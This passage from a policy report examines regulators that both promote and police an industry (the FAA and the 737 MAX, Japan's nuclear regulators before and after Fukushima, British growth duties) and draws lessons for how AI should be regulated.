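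The new agency's early work has included promotion. Schuler (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale* that the agency published a proposed notice for leasing seabed minerals six days after the order. The Interior Department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* had promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks". But on 3 August, Schuler (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* that the department wanted to loosen its rules on exploratory drilling off Alaska. The promise may have covered only the merger, and the department could have proposed the same change without merging the two bureaus.

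The merger's effect on safety will depend partly on arrangements the department has not yet settled. Burgum gave the agency's director nine months to set "clear internal lines of authority" for safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspection. The inspectors could end up with their own chain of command, as the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff did in 1961, but they would still be under a director who is also responsible for selling leases.

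## Aviation: the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, oversees airlines and runs air traffic control. In 1996 Congress deleted part of the agency's statutory duty to promote aviation but left its staff and structure unchanged. The FAA's later certification of the Boeing 737 MAX suggests that new wording in a statute is not enough to change a regulator's conduct.

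### A duty to foster aviation

The Department of Commerce was the first federal regulator of American aviation. The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) made it the commerce secretary's duty "to foster air commerce", and the same department licensed pilots and aircraft. Congress created the FAA in 1958. Experts had already advised Congress to set up an independent aviation agency, but according to the Michigan Law Review's *Air Law*, it took several disasters to make Congress act, including two collisions between military and civilian aircraft within a month.

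The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* gave the new agency a dual mandate. Its administrator had to regulate air commerce so as to "best promote its development and safety", and to treat the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" as in the public interest. Another section required the administrator to "encourage and foster" aviation in the United States and abroad. The Act did not specify whether safety or growth took priority when they conflicted.

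### ValuJet and the change of 1996

On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592, and the plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The hold contained oxygen generators, which can get hot enough to start a fire. In 1988 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of this kind. The FAA had declined because of the cost.

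The FAA also had doubts about ValuJet, a low-cost airline that was growing very fast. In February 1996 its staff drafted a memo suggesting that the airline might need to be recertified, but the agency did not act on it. After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña told the public that ValuJet was safe. The airline stopped flying in June after FAA inspectors found serious problems.

Lunken recalls in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and that Peña then called on Congress to re-examine the dual mandate. Congress changed the law in October through a section of *104th Congress Public Law 264* headed "Elimination of dual mandate".

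| Subject | Before October 1996 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | No ranking of safety against growth | Safety and security are "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Regulating air commerce | To promote its development and safety | To promote its safety |
| Civil aeronautics | Promote, encourage and develop it | Encourage and develop it, "including new aviation technology" |
| The administrator's general duty | Encourage civil aeronautics and air commerce | Encourage civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

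The section of the law changed less than its heading suggested. Congress removed the word "promoting" but kept "encouraging", and added new technology to the things the FAA should encourage. The negotiators who settled the final text explained in their report, the House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety.

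The new ranking gave officials a legal reason to put safety first. In 1998 the FAA finally required fire detection and suppression in cargo holds, though the 110 deaths probably influenced that decision more than the new wording did.

### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. Regulators in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The 1958 Act allowed the FAA to delegate work to private persons. In 2005, nine years after Congress changed the mandate, the FAA gave manufacturers more authority over this work through the Organization Designation Authorization programme.

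At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. An official with a dual mandate faces a similar conflict, and so would AI evaluators if the law let developers choose and pay them.

The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model and fitted larger engines to a 1960s design. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on one sensor, which measured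 the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. Drawing attention to new software that moved the controls would have made a simulator requirement more likely.

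| Date | What people at Boeing knew or did | What they told the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, though at least four authorised representatives knew |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid "a greater certification and training impact" | No sign that the representative who agreed to this told the FAA |
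| March 2016 | Managers approved a stronger version of MCAS that worked at lower speeds | Officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual hours later did not know about the change |
| June 2016 | A representative worried about false sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly | Nothing. Colleagues dismissed the concerns |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Nothing until after the first crash. A representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020 |

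FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to a fault like the one in the simulator within four seconds. Boeing recorded in at least six internal documents that its pilot took much longer, but no rule required it to send those documents to the FAA. The investigators acknowledge that in some cases the representatives broke no regulation by staying silent.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times in a few minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The same aircraft had malfunctioned the day before, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had worked out which switches would cut power to the part MCAS was moving, but the crew of Flight 610 did not know this.

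In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it was not repaired. The agency relied on a warning to pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

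### What the House committee concluded

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Its evidence includes two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, one about the MAX's rudder cables and the other about protecting the 787 from lightning. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system on the MAX after the company argued that this would be impractical and expensive. The system might have made the alarms in both MAX crashes less confusing.

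In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure". In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 56% of respondents in aircraft certification thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

The committee's Republicans dismissed the findings as "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the case rests on Boeing's own emails and documents, which are hard to dismiss that way. The investigators examined delegation only at Boeing, so their findings can't show how well it works at other manufacturers.

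A regulator with no duty to encourage aviation could have made some of the same mistakes. For example, the FAA could not act on the simulator test because nobody told the agency about it. The decision to keep the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash is different, because by then the FAA had its own estimate of the risk. The overruling of its experts is also different. Both happened more than fifteen years after Congress had made safety the highest priority, which is good evidence that the new wording was not enough. They are weaker evidence against separation, because Congress had not moved any work out of the FAA.

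### The 2020 law and later oversight

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It changed procedures instead of the FAA's mission:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf, and can fine companies whose managers interfere with their work.
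- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of a critical design feature.

These rules directly address the gaps in the MAX's certification and are more specific than anything Congress did in 1996. But manufacturers' employees still do much of the certification work, and the FAA must still encourage civil aeronautics. The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, but when two more versions of the MAX were going to miss it, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

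In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft within a day and stopped Boeing from building more than 38 737s a month. The limit cost Boeing a lot of money and lasted until October 2025, when the FAA raised it to 42. Mike Whitaker, the FAA's administrator at the time, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" before the accident, relying on paperwork audits when it should have done more inspections.

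The FAA has since returned some certification work to Boeing. In 2019 it stopped the company from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff issuing them in alternate weeks.

### Why flying became so safe anyway

Flying started becoming much safer long before Congress changed the FAA's dual mandate, which complicates the claim that such a mandate makes an industry dangerous. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–97, and then to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Accidents on American airlines killed 380 people in 1996, but between February 2009 and January 2025 no accident on a US passenger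 airline killed more than one person. Better engines, navigation and training explain much of this improvement, but the industry also had three advantages that made up for some of the FAA's weaknesses.

Aviation failures are hard to hide. A crash leaves wreckage, recordings and a list of the dead, and for decades crashes were frequent enough for engineers to learn from them what to fix. Frequent accidents also ease the multitask problem, because they make bad safety work easy to notice. Near misses are another source of evidence. NASA has collected confidential reports of them since 1976, partly because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. The 1996 law also let the FAA keep voluntary safety reports secret if publishing them would discourage people from reporting. Regulators may therefore have to keep some information secret in order to learn about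 dangers.

Aviation also benefits from an independent accident investigator. The 1958 Act gave accident investigations to the Civil Aeronautics Board instead of the FAA, although that board also had a duty to promote aviation. Congress moved investigations to the new NTSB in 1967 and made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, the same year it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The NTSB cannot make rules or ground aircraft, but it can demand evidence, publish its findings and blame the FAA by name, as it did over ValuJet's cargo hold.

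Independent investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a partial substitute for separating promotion from safety regulation. The regulator keeps both jobs, but it can't decide whether the public learns of its mistakes. The main weakness is that the NTSB usually investigates after people have died, and the FAA can ignore its advice, as it did from 1988 to 1996. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found 85 cases in about three years in which helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it. In January 2026 the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route too close to the airport's approach path.

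Airlines also have their own reasons to want safe aircraft. A crash destroys an expensive plane, kills the airline's crew and frightens away customers. ValuJet never recovered its reputation and dropped its name the year after its crash. This interest has limits, since Southwest wanted to avoid paying for simulator training that might have helped MAX pilots.

AI only partly shares these advantages. Some failures, such as a chatbot's bad advice or an agent that deletes a company's files, are common and easy to see. But if someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, investigators may never learn that the model was involved, and the first such case could kill far more people than a plane crash. The United States has no national board that can demand an AI developer's records after an accident and publish what it finds. Developers lose customers when their products fail, and businesses that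 buy AI want it to be secure. However, the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have used the product, so developers have less commercial reason to protect them than an airline has to protect its passengers.

### The space office

One part of the FAA, the Office of Commercial Space Transportation, still has an explicit dual mandate. It licenses private rocket launches to protect the public, and federal law also requires the government to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" those launches. The office joined the FAA in 1995, but the 1996 change did not alter its mandate. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that it had found no evidence that the two roles conflicted, but warned that they might as the industry grew.

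In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight over California, killing one of its two pilots. The co-pilot had unlocked part of the tail too early, and the designers had not protected the craft against that mistake. The NTSB found that the FAA's space office had missed gaps in the builder's hazard analysis, and had then waived some of its requirements without the builder asking. Staff told investigators about pressure to approve permits quickly, and said managers had removed some of their questions before sending the rest to the company.

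The office has also restricted the industry. It halted flights of SpaceX's Starship after several explosions, including one in January 2025 that made airliners divert around falling debris. No launch it has licensed has killed a member of the public. But to give the industry time to develop, Congress has barred the office until 2028 from making most rules to protect the people on board. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to speed up launch licensing and to put a political appointee in charge of the office.

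## Japan: a nuclear regulator inside the trade ministry

From 2001 to 2012 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. International reviewers accepted this arrangement in 2007. Four years later three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, and an inquiry by Japan's parliament, the Diet, found that regulators had known about the plant's weaknesses. In 2012 Japan created a separate regulator, as the United States had done in 1974. The new regulator has kept reactors shut at great cost to their owners, but it has let METI take over setting the limit on how long reactors may run.

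### How NISA worked

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) as a special agency attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which set energy policy within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). NISA reviewed reactor designs and inspected plants, but the METI minister signed the licences. The minister, a politician, was responsible for both safety and promotion and so had to resolve any conflict between them, though the law required the minister to put safety first.

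Japan had a second safety body outside METI, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) in the Cabinet Office. The NSC checked NISA's review of each licence application and gave the minister an opinion, which the minister had to consider but could reject. By 2007 the bodies involved had always reached a consensus, so either NISA's reviews were very good or the second check was not very demanding.

NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety, in two groups. The "experts" were mid-career recruits, mostly from the private sector, who were likely to stay at NISA. The "policy makers" joined METI after university and usually changed departments every two or three years, so they could go from regulating reactors to promoting them.

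The IAEA's reviewers treated this rotation mainly as a loss of expertise, but it also affects incentives. In Tirole's model of careers, officials work to impress whoever decides their next job. METI made that decision for policy makers at NISA, so ordering a power company to do something expensive might have damaged an official's career even if nobody at METI ever asked for leniency.

NISA also did some promotion itself. In 2011 Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant, disclosed that NISA had asked it to recruit local people to put favourable questions at a 2007 public meeting about nuclear fuel.

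### What the reviewers said in 2007

Japan had joined the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, so Article 8(2) required it to keep the functions of regulation and promotion effectively separate. Because the rule separates functions, a government can argue that one ministry may hold both, provided the promoters don't influence safety decisions. Under the IAEA's safety standard, the purpose of this separation is to let regulators make decisions "without pressure from interests that may conflict with safety".

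In June 2007, at Japan's request, ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing NISA against the IAEA's standards. They concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of METI's energy agency, and merely suggested that the law could make this clearer. They did not say that NISA was independent of METI as a whole, and it could hardly have been, because METI's minister made the licensing decisions.

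The reviewers also noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to survive, because it considered its plants safe enough already. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. This gap mattered most at Fukushima, but the reviewers did not include it among their high-priority issues.

The IAEA describes these reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit", and governments can ignore the results. A Japanese regulator later said that the 2007 team had raised a problem with inspections and that Japan never acted on it, according to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), an Associated Press story. The reviews were the main outside check on the treaty's separation rule, so the rule had little force in practice.

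### What the Diet's commission found

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment. The operators could not keep the fuel cool, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The Diet appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of Japan's science council. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident "manmade" and described several dangers that regulators had known about.

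| Danger | What the regulators knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A tsunami reaching the level of the site | From 2006 NISA knew that this could cut all power, and that the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had not prepared for it | NISA gave no specific instructions |
| A long loss of all power | In the early 1990s the NSC considered whether plants should prepare for this | The NSC asked the companies to explain in writing why they need not |
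| Loss of cooling after an attack | US officials told NISA about measures that American plants had taken after 11 September 2001 | NISA did not pass them on to the companies |
| A stronger earthquake than the plant was built for | The NSC tightened its guidelines in 2006, and NISA asked companies to recheck their plants | TEPCO put off finishing its check until 2016, and NISA did not stop it |

The commission thought the American measures might have prevented the accident. They included portable equipment for cooling a reactor after an explosion or fire.

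According to the commission, companies resisted new rules because the rules could interrupt their plants' operation and help people suing them. The regulators had told the public that the plants were already safe, so they were reluctant to announce that the plants needed changes. The commission called this regulatory capture. It said NISA's position inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power made the problem worse, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the accident.

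The commission's evidence supports the modest claim better. The NSC was outside METI, yet it handled the danger of a long blackout at least as badly as NISA handled the tsunami. But the NSC was not entirely free of promoters, because until 2001 its staff came from the Science and Technology Agency, which developed reactors.

### Other explanations

NISA's staff often knew less about the plants than the companies did. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach Fukushima Daiichi. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO did not give NISA the figure until four days before the accident. Even a fully separate regulator could not have acted on a calculation it had never seen, though it could have ordered its own after the warnings of 2006.

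Scarce expertise made this dependence worse. NISA relied on the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization for technical analysis and some inspections, and the government was cutting administrative posts by 5% over five years. NISA also lacked clear legal power to make old plants meet new standards.

The 2007 reviewers thought NISA tended to give the power companies orders and override them instead of listening to them, which doesn't fully fit the picture of a timid regulator. But an agency can be domineering about details and still avoid raising problems that would be expensive to fix, and checking paperwork was easier than asking TEPCO for a higher sea wall.

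In the English edition of the commission's report, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority. This explanation is hard to test, and it doesn't account for the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi but shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. Both plants had the same regulator and national culture, so the difference came from the company. A good regulator would have required similar caution from TEPCO.

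### The new regulator

One stated purpose of the *Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2012) is to solve the problems that arise when "a single government organization" both promotes and regulates nuclear energy. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the NSC in September 2012. It is an external body of the Ministry of the Environment and so is separate from METI.

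The Act also requires the NRA's chairman and four commissioners to exercise their powers "independently". They serve five-year terms, and the prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator can serve. Bankruptcy or imprisonment, among other things, disqualifies a member automatically. Otherwise, the prime minister can dismiss members only for incapacity or misconduct, and only with the consent of both houses. This gives them more protection from dismissal than American nuclear commissioners have had since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

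To stop the rotation of staff, the law created a "no-return rule", which bars NRA staff from moving back to offices that promote nuclear power. The law allowed exceptions in the first five years, but the lower house passed a resolution with it, *原子力規制委員会設置等に関する件*, asking the government to follow the rule's spirit as far as possible from the start. Another provision, quoted in the Cabinet Secretariat's *原子力規制委員会設置法*, required the government to merge the technical support body into the NRA, which brought more of the expertise in-house.

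The no-return rule removes an official's hope of a better job promoting reactors, but it doesn't stop METI officials from joining the NRA. Former METI officials took the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat in summer 2022, according to *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency* (2023), an editorial in the Asahi Shimbun. The industry could also influence the NRA through staff seconded from private companies, but the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, found that these secondees were not a particularly high share of the NRA's 1,064 staff in 2025.

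A new IAEA team visited in January 2016 and reported that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence (IAEA 2016). An earlier team had also called NISA effectively independent, so the NRA's own decisions are better evidence of its independence than the IAEA's reviews.

### The refusal at Tsuruga

After the Fukushima accident, owners needed approval from the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) under safety standards introduced in 2013 before they could restart their reactors. By September 2022 they had sought approval for 27 reactors and restarted ten, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group.

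The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has imposed large costs on companies. It refused to extend a deadline for building antiterrorism facilities, and Kyushu Electric, which missed the deadline, had to shut two reactors at its Sendai plant in 2020. In April 2021 the NRA issued a corrective order over security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The order stopped TEPCO from moving fuel there, so the plant could not restart until the NRA lifted the order in December 2023.

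The Nuclear Regulation Authority first refused a restart outright on 13 November 2024, for the second reactor at Tsuruga. The 2013 standards ban reactor buildings above active faults. Expert panels concluded in 2013 and 2015 that an active fault ran under this reactor, but its owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed and applied to restart it. Problems with the company's documents suspended the review for two years, according to S&P Global (2024).

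The dispute was about the K fault, a small crack in the ground. The NRA's reviewers had to decide whether it had moved in the last 120,000 to 130,000 years and whether it continued under the reactor. They could not prove either, but concluded that nobody could rule either out. World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024) reports that the company was "disappointed" and planned to do more surveys and apply again.

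The outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. The reactor might have passed if the NRA had needed to prove that the fault was active. Instead, the company had to show that the site was safe, so uncertainty counted against the company. At Fukushima, by contrast, uncertainty about the size of a future tsunami had given TEPCO a reason to wait.

The refusal is good evidence that separation and independence made a difference. ABC News called it a setback for a government that wanted to restart reactors faster. But the decision took more than eleven years after the first panel's conclusion. In *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault Under Tsuruga*, an analysis for CNIC, Kamisawa approves of the decision but argues that the NRA could have ended the review earlier. Kamisawa adds that the older regulators had overlooked a much larger fault 250 metres from the reactor, even though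 a standard reference book listed it in 1991.

### Moving the lifetime limit to METI

After the accident, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. The limit was in the law that the NRA enforces. In 2022, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government wanted reactors to run longer.

The NRA did not defend the limit. It had already said in July 2020 that how long Japan uses its reactors is a policy question for the promoters of nuclear energy, and it confirmed this in written answers, *＜原子力規制庁への質問＞について* (2023). On this view, the regulator's only job is to check whether each reactor meets the technical standards. The NRA thus used the principle of separation to justify giving a power to METI.

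The commissioners voted four to one for the change in February 2023. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who reviewed earthquake and tsunami risks, voted against it because he thought the NRA should protect the existing law. The Diet passed the change that May. According to JAIF, the 60-year limit is now in METI's electricity law and excludes periods when a reactor was shut for reasons such as NRA reviews. A reactor that opened in 1985 and was shut for ten years for such reasons could run until 2055, 70 years after it opened. The NRA must examine each reactor after 30 years and at least every ten years after that, and it can still refuse approval.

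The NRA's argument has some merit, because a fixed limit treats a well-kept reactor and a badly worn one alike, while regular examinations can reveal the difference. But a fixed limit protects the public when examiners miss something or come under pressure. Some parts also age even while a reactor is shut. CNIC's *炉規法・電事法改正の問題点* (2023) called the transfer a clear retreat from separating regulation and promotion.

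How officials prepared the change is more troubling than the argument for it. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the NRA's secretariat held seven closed-door meetings with METI's energy agency, starting in July 2022, more than two months before the commissioners asked for a review of the rules. The secretariat kept no records and did not tell the commissioners about the early meetings. It denied coordinating policy. The NRA later told it to record and publish such meetings, but not telephone calls. The commissioners were legally independent, but their staff had begun work on a new law with the promoters of nuclear power without their knowledge.

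### The regulator in 2026

The government now wants to build new reactors as well as extend the lives of old ones. In July 2026 it set targets to replace up to five reactors by the 2040s and up to 14 by the 2050s, according to *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news. METI drafted the policy, which calls for "maximum use" of nuclear power.

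The NRA has also relaxed the deadline that forced the Sendai reactors to shut down. Companies used to have five years from the approval of a plant's construction plan to finish its antiterrorism facilities. *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the NRA agreed to count the five years from when the reactor begins operating. *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the extension prevented a shutdown. The original deadlines may have been unrealistic, but the NRA enforced them in 2020.

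Even after separation, the regulator still depends on the companies for information. In September 2026 Chubu Electric said it would withdraw its applications to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, after an independent committee found that staff had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate earthquake data for the NRA (World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026)). The manipulation had gone on for years, and the company's president and chairperson resigned, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own test results could be deceived in the same way, whichever ministry it belonged to.

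## Growth duties on British regulators

Britain has no single AI regulator. Existing regulators apply the law to AI products in their own fields. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that diagnoses disease. The government asked these regulators to apply five broad principles to AI, including safety and fairness, but Smakman and Davies point out that it gave them no new statutory powers to do so. Since 2017 most of them have also had the growth duty, which ministers now want to strengthen.

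### What the law requires

Under section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, anyone carrying out certain regulatory functions must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider how acting only when necessary and in proportion to the problem would help growth. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Time is money* (2026) counts 61 regulators with this duty, including the ICO, the MHRA and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law. The exact number is debatable because the duty depends on what a body does as well as on a list of names. At a February hearing recorded in the committee's *Regulators and growth* (2026), a senior official said it was unclear whether the duty covered some lighthouse authorities.

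British courts have mostly interpreted phrases like "have regard to" in cases about equality law, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equal opportunities. In *Baker* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that officials did not have to reach a particular result. In *Brown* (2008), judges held that officials had to consider the matter in substance and with an open mind. If courts read section 108 in the same way, a regulator must think seriously about growth but can still conclude that safety matters more.

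Regulators must also have regard to the duty's statutory guidance, which the government revised in 2024. The guidance counts innovation, investment, competition, skills, productivity, trade and environmental sustainability as sources of growth. It says that the duty doesn't excuse companies that break the rules, and that regulators should not pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections. Part of the reasoning is economic, since a company that skimps on safety can take business from competitors that pay for it.

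The guidance applies to individual decisions. It also covers how regulators allocate resources, set enforcement policies and choose penalties, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The growth duty could therefore influence how many inspectors a regulator assigns to AI, before anyone complains about a particular product.

### Three strengths of duty

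Legislators can tell a regulator to care about the economy in weaker or stronger terms.

| Strength | What the regulator must do | British example |
|---|---|---|
| A matter to consider | Think about growth, then give it whatever weight is reasonable | The 61 regulators under section 108 |
| A secondary objective | Advance growth as far as its main aims allow | The two main financial regulators, since 2023 |
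| A mandate to prioritise | Put the economic goal first, with limited exceptions | The North Sea oil licensing authority, which from 2015 had to maximise the economic recovery of oil and gas |

The two financial regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which tries to keep banks and insurers sound. The North Sea authority could have such a strong economic mandate because a separate body, the HSE, regulates offshore safety.

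### A doubtful AI product under each duty

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI tool that marks chest scans as clear or suspicious. After an update, two hospitals report that the tool missed cancers. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the update caused the misses, and needs three months to find out. If it did, the tool will miss 20 extra cancers in that time. The regulator could leave the tool alone, suspend it, or require a radiologist to check every scan that the tool marks as clear, which would catch 18 of the 20.

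| Option for the three months | Expected extra missed cancers | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool alone | 6 | Nothing |
| Require a radiologist's check | 0.6 | £1 million |
| Suspend the tool | 0 | £5 million |

If the regulator only has to consider growth, it can choose either suspension or the check. It must take into account the extra £4 million that suspension would cost and be able to explain why avoiding the remaining risk is worth it. The company could ask a court to review a suspension, and would have a good case if the regulator had never considered growth or had overlooked the check. But the court would usually send the decision back to the regulator, which could suspend the tool again with better reasons. In England and Wales, judges must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been the same without the regulator's mistake.

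With a secondary objective, the regulator first asks what protecting patients, its main aim, requires. If it thinks the check is safe enough, it should choose the check, because it does less economic damage. If it thinks only suspension is safe enough, it can still suspend the tool. The company could now argue in court that the regulator had a safe way to advance growth and failed to take it. Judges would probably defer to the regulator on whether the check was safe enough, which is a technical question.

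A mandate to prioritise growth could reverse the decision. If the law required the regulator to let products stay on sale unless they were more likely than not to cause serious harm, a 30% chance would not be enough to suspend the tool. It would stay in use while patients bore the risk. The company would have a strong legal case against a suspension, because the regulator's own estimate would fall below the threshold. By contrast, when Japan's nuclear regulator refused to let the Tsuruga reactor restart, the owner had to prove that the site was safe.

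Patients could also challenge the regulator in court. If the regulator only had to consider growth and took no action against the tool, a patients' group could argue that the regulator had let the company's losses override its main job. If the statute required the regulator to prioritise growth, that argument would contradict the statute.

Most such disputes never reach a judge, but the threat of a lawsuit still influences regulators. Blair McDougall, then the minister responsible for regulation policy, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that regulators were "crawling with lawyers" and that this made them cautious. A stronger growth duty could make that caution benefit the company, because leaving a product on sale might become the legally safer choice for the regulator.

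### Pressure from ministers

The Conservative government reviewed the growth duty in 2023 and then extended it to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water. Parallel Parliament's *Economic Growth* (2024) records that ministers put the order extending the duty before Parliament on 6 March 2024, along with the new guidance, and that the order took effect in May. Ofcom also enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers some AI chatbots.

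After winning the July 2024 election, Labour asked regulators to do more for growth. That December, the prime minister and two colleagues wrote to 17 regulators, saying that "every department and every regulator should prioritise growth" and asking each regulator for five reforms. The letter could not change the regulators' legal obligations, despite its strong wording.

Ministers can also influence a regulator through appointments. In January 2025 they replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. According to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, the authority has no formal growth duty. Future chairs of any regulator can infer from the replacement what ministers want, whatever the statute requires. This weakens the authority's independence more than the separation between promotion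 and regulation, because nobody gave the authority the job of promoting an industry.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law for one regulator that matters to AI companies, the data protection regulator. The regulator already had to consider growth, and the Act also requires it to have regard, where relevant, to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, among other things such as children's need for special protection. Its principal objective still includes securing an appropriate level of protection for personal data.

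In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators specifically about AI. The template letter from the technology and business secretaries, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), asked each regulator to publish a plan by May 2026 for supporting safe innovation with AI. The plans were to cover guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes for products that change after approval, access to anonymised or synthetic data, and sandboxes, in which companies test products under special supervision.

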